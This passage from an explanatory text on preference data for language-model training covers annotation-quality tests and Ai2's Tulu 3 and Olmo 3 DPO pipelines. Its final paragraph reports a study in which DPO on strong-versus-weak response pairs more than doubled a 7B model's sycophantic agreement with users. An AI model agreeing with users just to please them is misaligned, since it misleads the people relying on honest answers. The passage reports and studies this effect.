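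Liu and colleagues also tested how much the care taken in labelling matters. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised a reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when they had written guidelines for each pair, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. Before this test, the three sets had given results within 0.6 points of one another, so differences between them can't explain most of the gain. Some of the noise in ordinary datasets must therefore come from a lack of time or information rather than differences in taste.

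These tests concern reward models. They don't show how much the same filter would improve a policy trained with DPO.

### Ai2's choice of response models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its models and their training data. For *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 had a language model judge responses from a pool of models, much as in UltraFeedback. Including responses from the model Ai2 was about to train gave better results than using only other models' responses.

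For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 built preference pairs without a judge, using the delta learning method of Geng and colleagues. Qwen3-32B wrote all the chosen responses and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones, for 200,000 prompts. Ai2 filtered the chosen responses for unsuitable topics and mentions of other developers' models, but left the rejected ones unfiltered because their errors might provide a useful contrast.

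Further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's responses made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. This suggests that the contrast within pairs helped, but it doesn't show that a gap this large was better than a smaller one. Ai2 also tuned the number of pairs, because stopping early improved the results.

The instruction-following version combined 125,000 pairs with one response from a strong model and one from a weak model, 125,000 pairs labelled by a GPT judge, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a side effect of this training, the tendency to agree with users to please them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of such agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the GPT-judged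 pairs gave a lower rate than training only on the strong-weak pairs. A strong model's responses may differ from a weak one's in ways that nobody meant to teach, and a filter that favours large gaps would not remove those differences.
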